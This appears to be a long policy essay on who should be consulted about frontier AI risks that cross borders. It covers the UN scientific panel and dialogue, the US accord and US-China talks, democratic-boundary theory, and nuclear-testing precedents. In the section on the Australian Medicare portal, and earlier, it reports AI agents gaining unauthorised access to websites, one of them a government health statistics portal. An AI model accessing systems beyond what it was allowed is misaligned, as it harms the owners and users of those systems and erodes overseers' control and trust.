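# Whose Voice Should Count on Frontier AI Risk That Crosses Borders

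## A few developers, worldwide risk, and the question of who is consulted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work firms do to build their successors. A general-purpose system can do many jobs it wasn't specifically designed for, such as writing software, answering biology questions and operating a computer. Few firms can pay for the computing power and specialist staff needed to train a frontier system, and nearly all that can are American or Chinese. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best known in China.

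A developer's host state is the country where it is based and whose law binds it. The United States and China are the most important host states for frontier AI. A host state can pass laws that force a developer to submit to inspection, delay a product or shut down. Other states have less power. They can keep a product out of their own markets, which gives large economies some leverage, but they cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training a model.

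In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues that a small number of private companies largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it, even though states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. He also objects to writing about what "we" should do about AI, because the word hides the difference between those who hold power over the technology and those who do not.

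Four kinds of harm could spread from these few firms to the rest of the world. Developers could lose control of a system and be unable to stop or correct it when it acts against their intentions. Attackers could use AI to break into banks, hospitals or power grids in any country with a network connection. Someone without advanced training could use AI to help make a biological weapon, and the resulting epidemic would spread beyond where it began. Automation could remove jobs, or shift income towards the owners of the systems, in economies that had no part in building them.

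A small case of the first two has already crossed a border. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Countries differ greatly in their capacity to respond to such an event. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, a comparison that HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* traces to the World Development Report 2026. But Gill told the journalist Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. Consulting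 the world on what frontier developers do would therefore leave much of AI's local harm unaddressed.

### Publics, lotteries and polls

The relevant public for a decision is the set of people who have a claim to be heard on it. Citizenship or residence identifies that public well enough for most national laws, but not for a decision in San Francisco or Hangzhou that could harm people in Lagos. Political theorists disagree over whether the claim comes from being affected by a decision or from living under the authority that makes it.

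Even a clearly defined public is usually too large to meet in one room, so organisers have to choose some of its members. One way is sortition, which is choice by lot. Organisers typically send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw the group by lot from those willing to come, using quotas so that its mix of age, sex, region and education matches the census. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way, often of around a hundred people, that hears evidence from experts and advocates, deliberates in small groups with facilitators, and makes recommendations. In a stakeholder consultation, by contrast, organisations with a known interest send representatives.

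A citizens' assembly also differs from an opinion poll, and it is a poor way to measure what a population currently thinks. A pollster might ask a thousand people whether developers should delay the release of a new model until an outside auditor has tested it. Most of them will have given the question little thought and will answer in a few seconds. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error at an even split is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points for a thousand respondents. For a hundred assembly members it would be about 10 points, and more in practice, because people who agree to spend several weekends on public policy are not typical of those who refuse.

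Members of an assembly can ask who would do the auditing, how long a delay would last and whether a rival abroad would release first, then attach conditions to their answer and give reasons for it. An assembly can therefore give a decision-maker a proposal that its members have tested against objections, rather than just the percentage a poll provides. By the end, however, the members know far more than the people they resemble and may no longer agree with them. Whoever picks the witnesses can also steer the result.

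### Company leaders and the host governments

None of the main channels through which people now try to influence frontier developers works in this way. The most audible voices belong to the heads of the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development of AI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wanted to press on, as HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* recounts. All five led American companies. The pace of AI matters to far more people than that, and Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, had already described the G7 meeting of June as a table for heads of state and technology executives, with everyone else looking on. (Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a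 non-profit organisation.)

The American government's main response to the September argument was an agreement with the companies. At the end of that month President Donald Trump and six firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a first compliance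 review by an independent board committee by the same date. The milestones the White House announced include no consultation of the public, American or foreign.

The United States is also discussing AI with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the statements the two governments made in September. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what these would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. In The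 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described one specific agreement, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

These talks could lower some of the largest risks for everyone, including people who have no part in them. But they involve only the two host states, and much about the incident channel remains open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would handle calls on each side. Neither government's published description includes a third country in those calls, even if an American AI agent damages a system there.

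### The two United Nations bodies

The United Nations is how most governments can take part in international AI governance. Many had no way to do so before 2025. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven wealthy members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, while a hundred or more states had joined none. In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, created two bodies to change this: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandates.

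The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so the United States and China can together fill at most four seats. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the Panel. Each year it must produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly required this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may describe a danger but may not tell governments how to respond. The Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with the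 growth of AI's capabilities, according to a UN press text carried by IT-Online.

The Dialogue is the political half of the arrangement. Governments meet once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, together with companies, researchers and civil society organisations. They hear the Panel's report and discuss themes including safe systems, human rights and shortages of computing power. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state, inspect a developer or delay a release, and the Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the work of both.

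The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international meeting on AI to bring together the UN's whole membership. The co-chairs counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so it is less certain how many of the 193 member states sent someone. Attendance also costs money, and the Assembly, which created the Dialogue within existing UN resources, only encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Still, Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

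People outside government could take part in the preparations, and organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI), while most other groups ranked safety first. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because the contributors selected themselves and included organisations as well as individuals. But it gives a reason to doubt that a government's priorities in the forum represent those of everyone else in the country.

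Universal membership also slows agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard for states to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. After months of consultations, the co-chairs still found differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

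### From Geneva to New York

The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the President of the General Assembly named its co-chairs, Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis (The Korea Times, *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, 2026). Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must lead talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

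Guterres tried to speed up the UN's work on AI before leaving office at the end of December 2026. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung described the summit's closing text as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The call has not so far given the UN any new power over developers.

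### A seat for every state

At the same summit, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Her government can now make that argument in New York, but the bank's customers have less direct access. They can vote for the government that sends the ambassador, write a submission to the co-chairs or support an organisation that attends. Even then, the forum has no authority over the laboratory.

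An American customer of an American bank is in a somewhat better position, because American voters choose the government whose law binds the firm. KJZZ noted that voters of both parties showed in the November 2026 midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked building of data centres, and politicians have to take account of that. Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections, so living in a host state does not guarantee a say either.

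Developers may consult people abroad, but the UN mandates, the milestones of the White House accord and the published terms of the US–China dialogue do not require them to ask or to respond to what they hear. Although every state has a seat in the UN forum, ordinary people outside the host states still have no channel that gives them a say over what developers build or when they release it. Proposals for a global citizens' assembly are one attempt to create such a channel.

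## Who has a claim to be heard: the affected, the governed and those with most at stake

Before anyone can convene an assembly that claims to speak for the public, someone has to decide who the public is. A democratic vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could vote, a difficulty known as the boundary problem. Suppose the decision is whether a firm in California may train a model more capable than any it has built before. Either Americans or the whole world could vote on whether foreigners should have a say, and the two votes might well have different results. But choosing either electorate would already decide whether foreigners belong to the public.

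Most states never have to decide directly who should get a vote, because wars, treaties and inheritance drew their borders long ago and the people inside them became the electorate. For a decision to train a frontier AI model, the choice of voters has to rest on a principle that people can defend. Theorists have proposed that a person's claim to be heard could rest on whether the decision affects them, whether they live under the authority that makes it, or how much they have at stake.

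### The people a decision affects

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects, or could affect, should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is valuable because people without a say in the decisions that shape their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control.

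*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms. The harmed countries send spies, and one sends soldiers, because they have no democratic way to influence a project on American soil. Like the billionaire, a frontier AI developer can act under the law of one country and impose a risk on all the others.

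The modern form of the principle comes largely from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also listed its awkward results. A city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning, and people who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly, a suggestion that comes close to a serious proposal in the case of frontier AI.

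Dahl was writing about governments, but it is a company that first decides to train a model. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) extends the principle to private corporations and foreign governments whose actions regularly or deeply affect people's interests. Under Fung's version, people abroad have a claim against both the company that wants to train the model and the host state that allows it.

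Much then depends on what "affected" means. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person's interests. If it must actually affect them, nobody can draw up the list of voters in time, because the list depends on the result. If the voters forbid a training run, for example, the people the model would have harmed are not harmed, and so may turn out to have had no right to vote against it. If a probable effect is enough, the list can be drawn up in advance, but it favours the firm's staff, its customers and workers in competing trades. It leaves out people who face a small chance of a very large disaster, even though that risk is the main reason for consulting the world.

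The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore chose "possibly affected" as the test in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Fung and Gray summarise his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. For the training decision, that means practically everyone alive, and arguably people not yet born.

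*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the whole approach, accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units. Almost any decision could affect almost anyone. A developer's choice of where to put a data centre might raise electricity prices, shift investment between countries and affect people on other continents. If all of them may vote on it, the principle no longer distinguishes local decisions from global ones.

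This objection to a general theory of democracy is hard to answer, but it is less serious for the claim about training a frontier model. "Everyone" is an informative answer there because a few executives and officials currently decide. The philosopher Carol Gould, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), rejects the all-affected principle as the foundation of democracy but allows that Goodin's worldwide version might suit truly global concerns such as climate change. She argues that applying that version to every issue would neglect local communities and shrink each person's contribution to almost nothing. An AI catastrophe could reach as widely as climate change, so her exception plausibly covers it.

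Gould also points out that someone would have to identify the people affected by each decision. That person's authority would need a source, which brings back the boundary problem, and powerful groups could use the task to keep their position. She proposes a narrower test, under which people gain a right to democratic input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. An AI-assisted epidemic clearly meets this test and a more expensive chatbot subscription does not, whereas Goodin's version treats them alike. But Gould's test sets no threshold for how likely the epidemic must be. Two people who put the chance at one in a hundred and one in a hundred million could both accept her principle and still disagree about whether a Nigerian farmer has a claim.

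### The people an authority binds

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a law or authority. It comes from the argument, which Fung and Gray trace to Locke and Rousseau, that citizens have political rights because their government can command them by force. The principle produces a fairly definite list of voters, and it explains why their votes should be equal, since the same law binds them all.

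A training run, however, binds nobody. The developer gives no orders to the public when it trains a model or when it releases one. Users have to accept terms of service, but they can refuse. The authority in the case belongs to the host state. On a strict reading, then, American residents have a claim to be heard on what American law lets the firm do, and a resident of Lagos has none, however badly the model might harm her. (Some theorists welcome that result and defend a public bounded by the state.)

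On a looser reading of who is governed, some foreigners also have a claim to be heard. Several theorists have argued that immigration law coerces people outside the border as well as inside it, because guards can stop outsiders by force, and that a state therefore owes them a part in making that law. A host state's rule on which foreigners may use a powerful model would be a comparable case. Accidents would not count, because they injure people without anyone commanding them to do anything, as when a hospital in Lagos loses its patients' records to a runaway AI agent.

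Fung examines two reasons for confining democracy to binding laws. The first is that only the state's commands threaten people's freedom. He replies that decisions without legal force, such as an employer's decisions about its workers, can restrict people's choices just as much. The second is that citizens can protect all their important interests through their own state's laws, so a say over those laws is enough. Fung treats this as an empirical claim and doubts that it still holds, given how far corporations and foreign governments now escape any one state's control. His doubt applies with some force to frontier AI, since no Nigerian law can stop a training run in California.

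Sean Gray, in the argument that he and Fung outline, focuses on the relationships of power that make particular decisions possible. He wants influence to go to people whom someone else is in a position to dominate. A country whose safety depends on a foreign company's judgement might qualify even if nothing has yet gone wrong. This extends the principle to private power, which it otherwise leaves out, but the principle then no longer gives a definite list of members, because dependence comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much of it counts.

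### Influence in proportion to stake

If dependence and harm come in degrees, influence could too. Fung and Gray think giving people influence in proportion to how much they are affected is a more natural reading of the all-affected principle than giving one equal vote to everyone above a threshold, although it is harder to put into practice. Existing institutions already approximate it. For example, a parent-teacher association is open to the parents and teachers of one school because the school's decisions affect them more than the neighbours. Angell and Huseby defend a strict version, in which the weight of a person's vote on a decision depends solely on how much that decision affects her interests, regardless of her weight in other votes.

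For the training decision, the strict version requires a unit for measuring stakes, and the choice of unit can change whose stake is larger. Suppose automation costs an American programmer $50,000 a year and a Kenyan call-centre worker $2,000. In dollars, the American's stake is 25 times as large. But if the Kenyan loses her whole income and the American loses a third of his, her stake is larger when measured by hardship.

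People also have a stake in what they could gain. The firm's founders and investors could make or lose fortunes on whether the run goes ahead, so a principle that counted every interest would give them some of the most heavily weighted votes in the world. Dahl's worry about rich taxpayers applies even more strongly here. Counting only basic human rights, as Gould proposes for democratic input, would exclude the investors' profits but still include the patient who needs a drug that the model might help discover.

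Nobody is well placed to measure who is exposed to which harms. The developer knows most about its model but also gains most from a low estimate of the danger. The host government may want its own firms to win. The UN's scientific panel has a more diverse membership and could publish estimates, but it could not dictate how they are used. If any such estimate determined voting power, every country that stood to lose by it would lobby against it.

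The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that participation rights based on interests need not be equal, since interests aren't. But unequal votes conflict with the idea that citizens count equally. Gould limits this conflict by keeping votes equal within a community and allowing unequal input only from outsiders who suffer the external effects of its decisions. Applied to the training decision, her division would let Americans keep equal votes over American law and give foreigners a right to input that varied with the danger to them.

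### Working out who is exposed

Rough arithmetic shows how far the people affected by such a decision would differ from the population of the host states. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *h* the chance that it would kill a given resident of a country, and *N* the country's population. The expected number of deaths there is *p* × *h* × *N*. The country's share of the world's expected deaths is *h* × *N* divided by the sum of *h* × *N* over all countries, because *p* is the same for every country and cancels out. People who disagree about whether a given catastrophe will happen can therefore still agree on who would bear it.

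If the catastrophe would strike everyone equally, *h* drops out too, and each country's share of expected victims equals its share of the world's population. Of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, about 1.4 billion live in China and 0.35 billion in the United States, so about 79% of the expected deaths would occur outside these two main host states. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would suffer about 18% of the deaths, compared with 4% for the United States.

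Human extinction is the clearest case of equal exposure. Most other disasters would fall unevenly. An epidemic, for example, would kill more people where vaccines and intensive care are scarce. Suppose hospitals in low- and middle-income countries other than China have weaker defences, so that a cyberattack is four times as likely to disable one of them as a hospital in China or a high-income country. If people everywhere depended equally on hospitals, the two host states' share would fall to 7%.

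But people do not depend on them equally, and a clinic that keeps its records on paper has less to lose from a cyberattack. Suppose also that a resident of those poorer countries is an eighth as likely as an American to need a hospital that runs on networked computers. Her total risk is then 4 × 1/8, or half the American's. Both multipliers are illustrative.

| Share of expected victims | United States and China | Other high-income countries | Everyone else |
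|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 1.75 | 1.05 | 5.4 |
| Everyone equally exposed | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| Hospital attack, weaker defences | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| The same attack, with less reliance on networked hospitals | 32% | 19% | 49% |

In every row, most of the victims live outside the host states, but the weight each person would get under a strictly proportional rule varies much more. Someone in a poorer country counts for four Americans in the third row and half of one in the last, though only one assumption about hospitals has changed. The large gap in cyber defence between rich and poor countries makes a multiplier above one plausible, but nobody could defend an exact value well enough to base votes on it. Combining several dangers would be harder still, because their probabilities would no longer cancel out. The figures support the claim that people outside the host states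 should make up most of any worldwide public, but they don't show how to divide seats among them.

### Votes and weaker forms of influence

A vote needs a closed list of voters and a rule for weighing their votes, so doubts about either are very damaging. Other forms of influence need neither. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council or the United Nations, joining a protest, and having a trade union bargain on one's behalf. They also describe a passive form, in which the law can oblige decision-makers to review how their decisions affect other people, who need do nothing themselves. Fung likewise counts indirect and passive influence alongside direct participation, and would keep adjusting who is included as the effects of an organisation's decisions change.

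For the training decision, the weakest of these would be a duty on the developer to assess and publish the risks to people abroad. A stronger duty would require the developer to hear from those people and respond to what they say. A power to delay the run until the developer had responded would be stronger still, and a vote on whether the run may happen would be the strongest. Gould describes a similar range, from taking outsiders into account to giving them full and equal participation, but she thinks decision-makers have to hear from distant people directly, not just imagine how they will fare.

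The boundary problem matters less at the weak end of this range. Wrongly including a million people in a consultation wastes some time and money, but including them in a close vote may change the result. Someone with an uncertain or modest claim can therefore still have a good case for being heard.

A firm can consult the public and then carry on as before. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that when a company runs a consultation, it usually controls both the questions and what happens to the answers. They add that the people affected by a general-purpose model keep changing as new uses and effects emerge, so even a careful choice of participants may miss some of them. They propose letting people contest decisions afterwards as well as take part beforehand. To contest decisions, people need the capacity to organise, independent sources of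 information, and institutions separate from the firm that can check it.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

The last of these conditions was missing in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent did reach aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

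OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Australians had been unable to do anything about it for almost three months because they did not know about it. In October, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

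In May, someone listing the people likely to be affected by OpenAI's internal tests would hardly have thought to include the users of an Australian statistics portal. A list of everyone possibly affected would have included them, along with everyone else who relies on a website. The strict all-subjected principle would have given them no claim on OpenAI, because OpenAI had no authority over them. A proportional rule would have given them very little influence if based on the harm done, though perhaps more if based on what a similar agent could do in a hospital's system.

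The case fits a more modest use of the all-affected principle that Fung and Gray describe, as a tripwire. When people suffer the effects of a decision they have no influence over, something may be wrong that deserves investigation. Australia's Parliament investigated through its existing joint select committee on AI, which questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to hear from academics, unions, banks and AI safety organisations. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports.

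On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He promised a regulator that could independently evaluate AI models and fine companies, and said mandatory safety and security rules would go to Parliament in 2027 (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Both companies had told Parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone. That discretion is the kind of power over others that concerns Gray. A reporting law would reduce it and give Australians some of the information that Cohen and Suzor consider necessary.

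Prosecution looks less likely. The federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is now considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government has not published the full review, so voters cannot check the reasoning behind the recommendations.

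Such an offence would bind an American company, most of whose staff cannot vote in Australia. Under the all-subjected principle, they would have a claim to be heard in Canberra, and to some extent the company already has been. Kwon flew in to testify, and OpenAI and Anthropic sent the committee written submissions. Australians have no comparable right to be heard before OpenAI trains its next model. Their government can complain to the company's chief executive, as Albanese did, or act with other states. Australia was among 22 countries that called for global oversight of AI three days before Albanese disclosed the breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

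Some Australian security agencies want to let frontier firms train models in the country so that the government can gain "access and influence" over them. That would give Australia some of the powers of a host state. A country with little spare electricity for data centres, or a market too small to matter to the firms, could not bargain for influence this way.

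## How distant people were heard in earlier decisions on risky technology

People without that kind of bargaining power have faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, power stations and genetically modified insects. Since the 1950s they have petitioned the United Nations, sued, used a treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, objected in public, and given or withheld consent. This usually got them some kind of hearing, but a project stopped only when someone who controlled it, or something it needed, decided to stop it.

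### Petition: the Marshall Islands, 1954

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time it governed the islands as a UN trust territory, under an agreement that required it to protect the inhabitants' health. On 1 March 1954 it exploded Castle Bravo, the largest hydrogen bomb it ever tested. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in it as if it were snow.

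According to *Addressing the challenges and barriers* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), the Americans then took two to three days to evacuate three of the atolls, Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrōk. The report also states that they knew doses on a fourth, Ailuk, would exceed the permitted limits, but left its people there because they judged the effort of evacuation too great for the health risk.

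Seven weeks after the explosion, 11 members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other islanders petitioned the UN, asking first for an immediate end to the tests (US Mission to the United Nations, *Petition from the Marshallese People Concerning the Trust Territory of the Pacific*, 1954). If the tests were absolutely necessary for the well-being of the whole world and could not take place elsewhere, the petitioners wanted the authorities to move people and their valuables to a safe distance beforehand, pay for lost land and houses, and train local medical staff to detect the dangers. They also wanted the authorities to teach safety measures, as nobody had told the people of Rongelap to stop drinking their water after the dust settled on it.

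The Trusteeship Council, which supervised such territories, had 12 member governments, including the United States. In July it considered three draft resolutions. The Soviet Union wanted the tests to end. India wanted them to stop until the International Court of Justice had advised on whether they were legal. Belgium, France and the United Kingdom proposed that the United States take precautions if it considered further tests necessary.

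Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, records the votes on three draft responses to the petition. The Soviet draft lost by nine votes to one, and the main paragraphs of the Indian draft lost by seven to two. The third draft passed by nine to three. The United States voted with the majority, although the complaint was against it, and five of the other eight governments that voted for the draft also ran trust territories.

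The UN Trusteeship Council's resolution, catalogued as *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954), is dated 15 July, 12 weeks after the petition. A British minister told Parliament that it took "full account" of the islanders' petition, according to Hansard (1954). He had a point, because the resolution recommended the precautions they had listed. But the petitioners had offered those precautions as a fallback, which let the Council grant them something without stopping the tests. The United States exploded another bomb in May, while the petition was pending. A second petition in 1956 received much the same answer, and OHCHR counts 49 tests after it.

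The islanders had a good claim to speak for the people exposed. Their committee acted for a congress with members from every municipality. The 111 signatures represented only about 1% of the population, but collecting more would have taken three months because a ship had to visit each atoll. But several signatories worked for the American administration, including Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, who travelled to New York to address the Council. A note to Gerig's memorandum quotes an American official who praised Heine as an effective spokesman for both the Micronesians and the administration. The petition begins with an assurance to the UN that the petitioners do not reject American rule. This may have been sincere, but they also had reason to be polite to a government they depended on.

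The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test, the Worst Nuclear Test* credits the Bravo disaster with helping to start the movement that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, which caused great public anger in Japan, so it is hard to say how much the petition contributed.

Compensation has taken far longer. An agreement that took effect in 1986 bars the Marshallese from suing the United States over the tests. A tribunal assessed their losses at more than $2.3 billion, but the United States had provided a fund of only $150 million, and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) reports that no claimant has received full payment. In 2024 President Hilda Heine asked the UN to apologise for failing to heed the petition (Global Voices' *Marshall Islands demands justice for US nuclear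 testing in the Pacific* (2024)). OHCHR presented another report on 1 October 2026 and said there had still been no just settlement. The United States maintains that it has settled all claims, and its seat at the session was empty (Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy*). A Marshallese senator, David Anitok, told the meeting that the UN's trusteeship had failed his people (Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires américains* (2026)).

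### Court: Australia and New Zealand against France, 1973–74

France did not join the 1963 treaty. From 1966 it tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere above French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand, which had both voted with the United States in 1954, sued France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973.

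Australia said that fallout from France's nuclear tests had landed on Australian territory. France answered that the quantity was negligible and endangered nobody, but it sent no lawyers to court and filed no defence. The judgment of the International Court of Justice (1974) records that, within a week of Australia's filing, the French ambassador called the Court "manifestly not competent" and asked it to drop the case.

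The judges could still issue an interim order, and did so six weeks after the filing, by eight votes to six. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973) required France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the case ended. New Zealand obtained a similar order. France then carried out two more series of tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974. Australia called this "a clear and deliberate breach", but the Court could not force France to obey.

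During 1974, French leaders announced that they would end atmospheric nuclear tests after that year's series. On 20 December, 19 months after Australia filed its case, the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to judge, because its leaders' public statements had bound France to stop (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974). The Court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

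The lawsuit's effect on French policy is uncertain. The French foreign minister had reportedly said that France now had the technology to test underground, so it may have been ready to move its tests there anyway. France kept testing under the Polynesian atolls until 1996. But the judgment made a political announcement, which a later president could have reversed, legally binding.

Only states can be parties before the Court. The elected governments of Australia and New Zealand could act for their people. The people of French Polynesia lived much closer to the explosions, but only France could have represented them. Fiji applied to join the case a week after it began. The Court postponed its decision on that request until it had dealt with its own jurisdiction, and the case ended before it ruled on the request.

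### Cross-border assessment: the Espoo Convention and Hinkley Point C

A lawsuit usually comes after the first harm. The Espoo Convention is meant to give neighbouring countries a say before a project starts. States adopted it in 1991 in the Finnish city of Espoo, as the UK government's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects*, a guide to planning procedure, explains. It covers projects in one country that are likely to cause significant environmental harm in another, and the procedure has five main steps:

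1. The country planning the project notifies any country it is likely to harm significantly, no later than it informs its own public.
2. If the notified country wants to take part, it receives documents describing the project, the alternatives and the expected effects.
3. People in the areas likely to suffer those effects can comment on the documents.
4. The two governments consult each other about alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.
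5. The country with the project makes its decision, taking account of the comments and consultations, and sends the other country its reasons.

A neighbouring country can question a project in this way and perhaps slow it down, but it cannot veto it. It may never be officially told of the project, because the country that wants to build first judges whether harm abroad is likely.

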